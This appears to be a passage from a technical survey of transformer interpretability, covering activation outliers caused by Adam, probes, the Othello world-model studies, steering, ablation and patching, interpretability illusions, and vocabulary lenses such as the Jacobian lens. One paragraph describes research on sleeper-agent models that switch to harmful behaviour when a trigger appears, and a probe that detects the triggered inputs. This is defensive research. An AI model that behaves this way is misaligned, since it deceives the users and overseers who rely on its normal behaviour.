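Elhage and colleagues then examined the possible causes, the most obvious being LayerNorm. When they removed its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate, the model performed just as well, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

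Elhage and colleagues next tested whether numerical precision could explain the outliers, since a computer loses accuracy when it adds numbers of very different sizes and might do better with large features on their own axes. Rotating the finished model had already shown that its predictions don't depend on the choice of axes. To test training as well, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. In one, all layers shared one rotation, so they computed in one set of axes and communicated in another. In the other, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models trained as well as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But the outliers reappeared in the shared-rotation model when its stream was viewed in the axes the layers compute in. With independent rotations, only small tails remained. The outliers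 therefore follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they grow large only when many layers share those axes.

That pointed to Adam, the optimiser that trains most transformers. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Adam also divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. Suppose the gradient stays at (1, 0.1). Gradient descent steps along (1, 0.1), and Adam steps along (1, 1). If the same two weights are stored in axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Turning the axes has changed the direction in which Adam moves the model, which would not happen with gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam by ruling out other explanations, and they called this conclusion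 provisional because a mechanism nobody had thought of could still be responsible.

Others have since run the missing experiment. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same final loss. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured a kurtosis in a GPT-2 model of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each entry, and about 3 with gradient descent. The gradient-descent model was also the worst at predicting text, so this comparison alone could mean that outliers accompany good training. The smaller experiment makes that less likely, because both of its models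 reached the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues have a better argument, based on OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients with orthogonal matrices before computing the running averages. It keeps Adam's rescaling but applies it along axes other than those of the weights. Together with a change to attention that did not remove the outliers by itself, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. Adam's exact settings seem to matter less. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that outliers also appear when Adam averages over a much shorter stretch of past gradients than usual.

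Elhage and colleagues found that rotating only the stream did not make training worse, but Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the parameter space. The two results may be compatible, because a rotation of parameter space can mix weights of any kind, and Adam may well benefit from the stored axes somewhere else in the network. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that in a much simpler model, a product of two matrices, gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo work the same way when the basis is rotated, while Adam and RMSProp don't. If this carries over to transformers, those trained with Muon should have weaker outliers.

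*S2D* (2026) concludes from the earlier experiments that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation and that models don't need them. To reconcile this with the damage from removing outliers, one has to distinguish the large component from the axis it lies on. Rotating a finished model spreads the component thinly over all coordinates without changing its length, and deleting it would do exactly as much harm as before. The removal experiments are therefore evidence that the model relies on a large component, while Adam accounts for its lying along a stored axis. A kurtosis of 3 in a model trained with OrthoAdam doesn't show whether the component has gone or has merely spread out.

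### Special is not the same as readable

An axis is statistically special if its values are distributed differently from those along a random direction, whether or not they track a concept, so none of this shows that the axes have meanings. For example, an axis with the value 60 at every token would be very special but would carry no information. Conversely, a direction in a rotated model could track French perfectly while the stream's kurtosis is 3, the same as a normal distribution's.

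Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier channels have no meaning, because the same ones stand out whatever the input. That is a fair inference about the constant part of their values, but the variation around it could still follow something, and the correlation with token frequency suggests that it sometimes does. Massive activations also mark certain positions, such as the start of the text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with outlier channels, but they don't present it. (The word "privileged" has other uses as well: Guda applies it to geometry organised around the direction of the predicted token, which is not a coordinate axis.)

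### Reading concepts from plus and minus signs

*Bag of Dims*, by Nalagatla at Amazon Web Services, makes the boldest claim for the stored axes. It claims that each coordinate's sign encodes content and its size encodes confidence, so one can read concepts from the stream without learning a rotation.

The method runs each vocabulary token through the model on its own and keeps only the signs. For a category such as animals, Nalagatla picks 50 example tokens and gives every axis the score

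(1 + |p − q|) / 2,

where p is the share of examples with a positive value on that axis and q is the share for the rest of the vocabulary. An axis that is positive for 80% of animal words and 30% of other tokens scores 0.75, which is the threshold for inclusion in the category's list. A new token then gets one point for each listed axis on which it has the expected sign.

Nalagatla tried this on four language models (Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B), two vision models and an audio model. The number of word categories with at least one axis above the threshold ranged from 137 of 175 in Gemma to all 175 in Mistral. The combined score separated members of a category from other tokens with an AUC (the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member) of 0.975 to 0.993. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) put a start-of-text marker before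 each token, and all 175 categories then passed in Gemma.

The signs clearly carry information. In the newer paper, the best axis for a category scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, while the best axis for a random set of 50 tokens rarely scored above 0.65. In untrained copies of the models, no category passed in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral. Replacing every entry of the final vector with its sign (plus or minus 1) preserved 56–94% of the top-five accuracy in predicting the next token, and shuffling the signs across coordinates reduced it to zero. The signs also depend on context. The word "train" matched 93% of the expected signs for vehicles when it meant the vehicle, but 45% in "train the network".

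These controls don't test whether the stored axes matter. Random token sets control for chance, untrained models control for the architecture, and shuffled signs would ruin the prediction in any set of axes. A control for the axes would repeat the test on a randomly rotated stream, which neither paper reports. There is good reason to think much of the method would still work after the rotation. In randomly chosen axes, two vectors at an angle θ (in radians) are expected to agree in sign on a share 1 − θ/π of the coordinates, which is two thirds for vectors 60 degrees apart and half for perpendicular vectors. With 4,096 coordinates, the share typically differs from this by less than 0.01, so counting matching signs gives the angle to within a degree or two in practically any basis.

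Nalagatla also uses trained probes as evidence. A linear probe beat the sign count by only 0.018 in AUC, and a small neural network did no better than the linear probe. But a linear probe can weight the coordinates in any combination, so its success is equally consistent with a concept that lies on the axes and one that lies along some other direction. The score of the best single axis is the figure most likely to depend on the basis, and repeating the test in a rotated basis would show by how much.

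The interventions are also evidence against single axes having meanings. Nalagatla reversed the signs on a category's axes in a late layer and measured the logits of its tokens. The logits fell by 5 to 24 in 18 of 20 combinations of model and category, compared with at most about 4 when he reversed the same number of random axes. Reversing one axis did nothing, and the effect began only at roughly 200 to 500 axes. As a further control, he forced the same axes to their expected signs. This changed little, but he acknowledges that most of them already had those signs. In Qwen3-32B, reversing the signs worked at layer 60 and failed at layer 48, although the category was almost equally detectable at both. A fixed pattern of signs over hundreds of axes is effectively a direction, so these results support the claim that some directions are readable and used, but not the claim that a single coordinate,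 such as coordinate 17, has a meaning.

### Training a model to have readable axes

One can also train a model in a way that encourages its axes to have meanings. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI with most of their weights forced to zero. This constraint deliberately breaks the rotation symmetry. A component that reads one coordinate with the weights (1, 0) needs two nonzero weights, (0.71, 0.71), after a 45-degree rotation. Because the number of nonzero weights is limited, training favors components that read and write along the axes. As the weights became sparser, the stream's vectors did too.

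For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. Deleting only the circuit severely impaired the model on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Small circuits make it much easier to work out what a channel does, but they don't guarantee that every channel has a meaning we can state. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had an explanation, far more than in dense models.

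At a given size, a sparser model predicts text less well. Comparisons at equal loss don't show this, because the sparse model has to be larger to reach the same loss. Gao and colleagues found that larger models ease this trade-off, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards. For existing dense models, they propose "bridges", linear maps that are trained together with a sparse model and convert between its stream and the dense one. The readable axes are then the sparse model's, and reaching them from the dense model's stream requires a learned change of coordinates.

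## Finding a direction for a chosen concept and testing whether the model uses it

Labelled examples are enough to find a candidate direction for one particular concept, such as French, without finding a new set of axes for the whole stream, but it is harder to show that the model uses that direction.

### Two ways to get a direction

Both standard methods start with stream vectors from one layer and one token position, some from texts with the concept and some from texts without it. A linear probe learns a weight vector w and a constant b so that

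P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

fits the labels as closely as possible, and w then gives the direction. A probe for more than two classes has one weight vector per class. The other method, the difference of means, needs no training:

d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it).

The two methods can give different directions. In Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates two classes is S⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means and the matrix S describes how vectors scatter around the average of their own class. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, point out that S⁻¹d points the same way as d if the scatter is the same in all directions. Suppose instead that French texts average (2, 0) and English texts (−2, 0), and that S has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so both classes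 spread three times as far along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). The difference of means is then (4, 0), while the best separating direction is (5, −4). If the vectors are normally distributed, using the first direction classifies 81% of texts correctly and using the second classifies 93%, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels some of the noise that both coordinates share.

The difference of means is better for changing the stream, because adding (4, 0) moves the average English vector exactly onto the average French one, which no multiple of (5, −4) does. Neither method works if the classes differ only in spread. For example, if the projection is always 0 for one class and equally often 1 and −1 for the other, both classes have the same mean, and no threshold on a weighted sum separates them properly.

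In practice, researchers compute a difference of means at many layers and positions and keep one of the resulting vectors. According to Pham and colleagues, researchers often choose the vector whose addition has the strongest or most interpretable effect. With 32 layers and 5 positions, they pick the best of 160 candidates, so the final test has to use texts that were not used to choose it.

### My discs and yours

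The best-known lesson about probes comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. Memorising games can't explain this result, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal top predictions only 0.02% of the time.

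Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% or more in an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of neurons reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% in the untrained network. They concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

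*Emergent World Representations* tested whether the model used this encoding of the board by changing the residual stream with gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one square as holding a different disc. If the edited board had N legal moves, the paper took the model's N highest-ranked moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

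Changing the labels was enough to make the Othello board readable to a linear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which raised the probe's best accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently reports almost the same accuracies, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last, and reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model.

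The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if the product m·t is 1 and white if it is −1. Black corresponds to the (m, t) pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear readout can separate the two colours, as the earlier example with two neurons showed. A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty. About half of them are, on average, so a probe that got all of these right and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, as Nanda and colleagues measured. The nonlinear probe did better because it could compute the product.

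One of their baselines looks odd because their probe scored only about 35% on an untrained network, less than it would get by always answering "empty". A fairer baseline is probably the 71–73% that Li and colleagues' linear probes reached on an untrained network, and 99.6% is still far above that.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board, with a much simpler operation than gradient descent. They added a multiple of the probe's direction to the stream,

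h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The directions are therefore used as well as readable.

The edits had to cover several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may undo the edit. Li and colleagues had seen something like the second effect in one example, where they flipped a disc at one layer and the next layer largely restored it. An edit at a single layer can therefore fail even though the model uses the direction.

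The model's weights also provide evidence, without any edits. In Othello, a square stays occupied once a player has placed a disc on it. First-layer attention heads should therefore transmit the fact that someone has played A4 by writing a vector that points away from the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". Nanda and colleagues computed the heads' output from the embedding and the heads' matrices, and its cosine similarity with the "empty" direction averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. They also found heads that attend only to one's own moves or only to the opponent's, as expected of a model that tracks "mine" and "yours".

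The model also seems to have a way of finding legal moves without first computing the whole board. From about move 30, the correct moves can often be decoded at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may suffice. Editing the board still worked in this phase, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so the model uses the directions even when it seems to have a simpler method as well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the later research as evidence that the model updates the board and then predicts moves from it. That seems right as a description of the main method, but it leaves out the simpler one the model may also use in the endgame.

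Nanda and colleagues see the failed probe for black and white as a case of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example from physics, a network that computes gravity has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. One can describe this neuron equally well as a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance.

If a researcher may keep redefining the concept until a linear probe succeeds, a failed probe is no longer evidence against anything. The labels "mine" and "yours" are well supported because they are simple and also explain the effects of the edits and the behaviour of the attention heads, neither of which was used to train the probe. A redefinition that only raised the probe's accuracy would have much weaker support.

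### Why a high score is weak evidence

A probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control version of part-of-speech labelling. Each word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

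They applied this to ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points while barely lowering accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

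Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore "a pure memorizer", which a real tagger should not be. So selectivity measures how easily a probe memorises words, and cannot prove that the remaining accuracy comes from grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure,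 the length of the message needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the stream vectors. The message is longer if the probe is complicated or makes mistakes, so a concept counts as easy to extract only if a simple probe is accurate.

Linear probes trained on plenty of data are less likely to memorise, but correlated concepts are a problem for any probe. Suppose half the texts in a collection are French and half are English, and 95% of the French texts are recipes but none of the English ones are. If a model has a direction for cooking but none for language, a probe for French can still reach 97.5% accuracy by using the cooking direction. Testing the probe on new texts from the same collection won't reveal the mistake. On texts where cooking and language are independent, its accuracy drops to 50%.

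The best control tests for the particular correlation that a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written chain of reasoning succeed when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early states but removes any other link between a state and its success. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain the scores, though some other correlate might.

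A direction can score highly on a classification test because many other directions would too. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when they encounter a trigger. Researchers computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projections onto this direction identified triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers attributed this to triggered and untriggered inputs lying so far apart that many directions separate them. The direction is therefore useful for detecting triggered inputs, but its high score is not evidence that it represents danger.

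Since a model may also leave a decodable concept unused, Barez and colleagues recommend probes for generating hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

### Adding, ablating and patching

Nanda and colleagues' edit, adding αv, is the simplest intervention, but the researcher has to choose α. A small α may do nothing, and a large one can push the stream so far outside its normal range that a change in the output is little evidence of how the model processes ordinary text. A good test therefore compares the effect of adding αv with that of adding random vectors of the same length, and checks that the output changes as the direction's stated meaning predicts rather than just getting worse.

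Ablation removes a direction instead. For a unit vector v,

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For example, ablating (1, 1)/√2 from (3, 1) subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), whose projection on the removed direction is zero. If the model's performance on a task depends on the concept, ablation should lower it. But if the projection is usually near 5, zero is an unusual value, and replacing the projection with its average disrupts the model's other computations less.

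A concept may also survive the removal of one direction. Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect the concept. Each removal can delete part of other concepts too. Barez and colleagues warn that performance may stay the same even if the model normally uses the removed information, because the model may have a second copy or another route to the same output.

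Patching takes the new value from another run of the model. In its original form, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. To patch only along a unit vector v, from a source run A into a base run B, one computes

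h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Patching along v replaces the base run's projection on v with the source run's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged, so it needs no scaling factor α. Researchers patch with vectors from many methods. They also swap vectors from the Jacobian lens, which links the residual stream to words the model is disposed to produce.

Ablation mainly tests whether a model needs a direction, while patching tests whether the direction is enough to bring about the predicted change. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction v that makes the patch work best. It needs no probe, but because it optimises the patch's effect, that effect is no longer an independent test of the direction.

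### A patch that works without the model using the direction

A successful patch does not prove that the model uses the direction. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The later layers read only the second coordinate, which is 0 on all real texts, so the concept has no effect on the output.

Suppose we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the source (−1, 0) into the base (1, 0). Their projections on v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds −√2·v = (−1, −1) and gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved from 0 to −1, even though neither coordinate carried the concept to the output. Patching along the first axis gives (−1, 0), which produces the same output as the base. Patching along the second axis changes nothing, because both vectors have a 0 there. Patching along the diagonal changes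 the output because it uses the difference between the runs on the first axis to change the second coordinate, which affects the output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this problem an interpretability illusion. The paper calls a direction "disconnected" if later layers ignore it, and "dormant" if it could affect the output but doesn't vary on real data. The diagonal in the example meets the earlier definitions of both a readable and a used direction, because its projection tracks the concept and changing that projection changes the output. Those definitions must also require that the effect not depend on a part of the direction that later layers ignore.

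Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little.

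They used DAS to find a direction in this MLP's neuron activations that carried the position of the names. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. Patching the whole MLP layer instead strengthened the preference by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the MLP's output matrix discards and a part that it passes on. Patching along the discarded part necessarily had no effect, and patching along the other part removed only 13.5% of the preference. Most of the effect therefore required both parts together, as in the two-dimensional example.

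A direction in the residual stream itself did much better. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. After a comparable split, the relevant part of the direction still removed 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP. This may be because the output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Many components read from the stream, including the unembedding, which leaves little room for a direction that affects none of them. But a single head doesn't read most of the stream, so a claim about what one head uses needs the same check.

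### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, such patches reveal facts about representations spread over several directions. The two-dimensional example can be read this way. Let a and b be the projections on (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The second coordinate then equals (a − b)/√2. On real texts, a and b both track the concept and their effects on the output cancel exactly, but when a alone is patched, the effects no longer cancel.

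Makelov and colleagues had considered this description. Their results suggest that almost every MLP between two components that communicate a feature contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that so many MLPs hold pairs of meaningful signals that always cancel. Algebra can't determine which description is right, but under either one, the concept has no net effect through this part of the model on ordinary text. The patch therefore shows that the direction can control the output, but not that it normally does.

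Wu and colleagues also claim that the test for illusions rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful. The example is a small network that turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The third axis carries the signal, and patching along it from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues remove the part of this axis that doesn't affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that patching along the remainder raises the output only to 1.8. The faithful axis therefore looks like an illusion under the test, because only 20% of the effect remains.

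That figure comes from the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. The formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference between the runs and once to add it, so the length alone shrinks the effect to 0.45², or 20%. With the vector scaled to length 1, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Scaling therefore reduces the problem, contrary to the footnote in the reply.

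The correction doesn't fully fix the test. In the same network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues call this direction illusory, but the test passes both it and the third axis, because removing the part that the output ignores leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1) in each case. They acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small network, since rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions, but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

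The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as finding nothing, because GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples and their own studies often reach success rates around 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in logits, because several components usually contribute to one signal. If patching one component removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, that component matters even if patching it alone rarely flips the answer, and patching three such components together would flip it. The logit shift seems the better measure for a single MLP. But a direction that is supposed to carry the whole signal in the residual stream should also flip the answer, and patching along the residual stream direction did so in 74.8% of cases.

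### Comparing ways of finding directions

A direction that detects a concept well may steer the model badly, so a comparison of methods has to test both. Barez and colleagues list RAVEL, MIB and AxBench (2025) as benchmarks for the causal and behavioural properties of representations. Researchers have used interventions to compare differences of means, directions from DAS, and features from sparse autoencoders. Pham and colleagues cite growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than linear baselines. That comparison covers concepts that already have labelled examples, but sparse autoencoders need no labels, and their main attraction is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to label.

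Barez and colleagues warn that even when steering succeeds, the added vector may have changed several features at once or worked through an unintended pathway. They cite Makelov and colleagues' result as an example. A direction found on one set of texts may also fail on another, because some directions shift with context.

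## Reading the stream through the model's vocabulary

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has chosen and labelled. The unembedding needs no labels, because it already holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. At the end of the network, the model projects the residual stream onto these directions to compute the probabilities of the next token. Methods called lenses use the same vocabulary to read earlier layers, although the architecture doesn't guarantee that the tokens describe what those layers represent.

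### Three lenses

An author writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding W_U to the stream vector h of an intermediate layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where the softmax turns scores into probabilities. This is what the model would predict if it skipped all remaining layers, so the lens assumes that a direction already means what it will mean at the end. Near the end that is plausible, because few layers are left to change anything. Further down it can easily fail. Suppose the unembedding rows for "car" and "Mars" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but an intermediate layer stores Mars as (1, 0). A later layer multiplies the first coordinate by (−1, 1) and adds the result, so the final vector is (0, 1) and the model can say "Mars". At the intermediate layer, the logit lens gives "car".

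The tuned lens, which Belrose and others proposed in 2023, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)).

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the lens's prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The lens requires only that such a map can predict the output, and in the example training could produce an A that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). But this training target penalises the lens for showing intermediate steps. If the model is certain to answer "red", a lens that splits its probability equally between "red" and "Mars" has a loss of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while a lens that puts all its probability on "red" has a loss of zero. Even if the stream so far shows only that the next word is a colour, the lens does best by predicting the most likely colour.

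Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, replaced the trained correction with a measured one. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)),  where J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a tiny change to the stream at position t changes the final stream at position t′. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In the example, J has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and the lens gives "Mars". Each token's row of W_U J is its J-lens vector. This is the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average, and for "Mars" it is (1, 1).

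The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. The J-lens instead assumes that later layers respond roughly linearly, and similarly enough from text to text for an average to be useful. Averaging also separates "Mars" from "red". A Mars component raises the score of "red" only in texts that ask about the planet's colour, but it raises the score of "Mars" wherever the model might soon mention the planet. But averaging also makes the lens miss some directions. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero.

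Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of its depth. The answer to one prompt is "red", and the model has to work out "Mars" as an intermediate step. The J-lens gives "color" in the lower middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards.

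They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other two lenses.

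The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a feature rather than a defect. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text, so a lens can predict better without extracting more information from the stream.

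### How much of the stream the J-lens covers

There are more J-lens vectors than the stream has dimensions, and they can span the whole stream, so some weighted sum of them may reproduce any stream vector. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. A search algorithm finds the point in the J-space closest to a given stream vector. That point is the vector's J-space component, and subtracting it from the vector gives the remainder.

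A sparse sum of random directions can also explain part of a vector. For any vector with 4,096 entries, the 25 best-aligned directions in a dictionary of 100,000 random ones explain about 8% of its squared length. Gurnee and colleagues therefore stopped adding J-lens vectors when the next one improved the reconstruction less than another random direction would, which was typically at about 25 in the middle layers. At that point, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than random directions did, so most of the stream's variance lies outside the J-space.

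In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of comments that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suspect that a count of 25 active vectors overstates the number of ideas, since several tokens can describe one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked among the top 25 tokens in any middle layer at a given comma, and only one or two did at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 ranked in the top 25 in some middle layer after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. "Whale" in a readout may therefore mean only that the text is about animals.

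The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The scores there have an excess kurtosis near zero, and the top token stays the same from one position to the next barely more often than it would if the positions were shuffled. Readable words appear from about layer 38 to layer 92, and in the last few layers the next-token prediction replaces them.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the J-lens fails so far from the output. In an experiment that didn't use the lens, they found a change at about the same depth. They replaced a country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In the early layers the stream vector moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly. So the boundary is probably real,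 but the early layers may still hold nameable concepts, because a smoothly varying vector can carry one too.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another during a run. With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix V, they computed

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the weights of the two vectors in h, and σ exchanges the weights. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for spider and (0.6, 0.8) for ant. The stream vector (3.6, 0.8) contains spider with weight 3 and ant with weight 1. Exchanging the weights gives (2.8, 2.4), and anything perpendicular to both vectors stays as it was.

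When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing spider with ant at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the answer for the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

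Swapping the vector for "spider" might work only because that vector contains a little of "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors of the answers and varied the layers at which they made each swap. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

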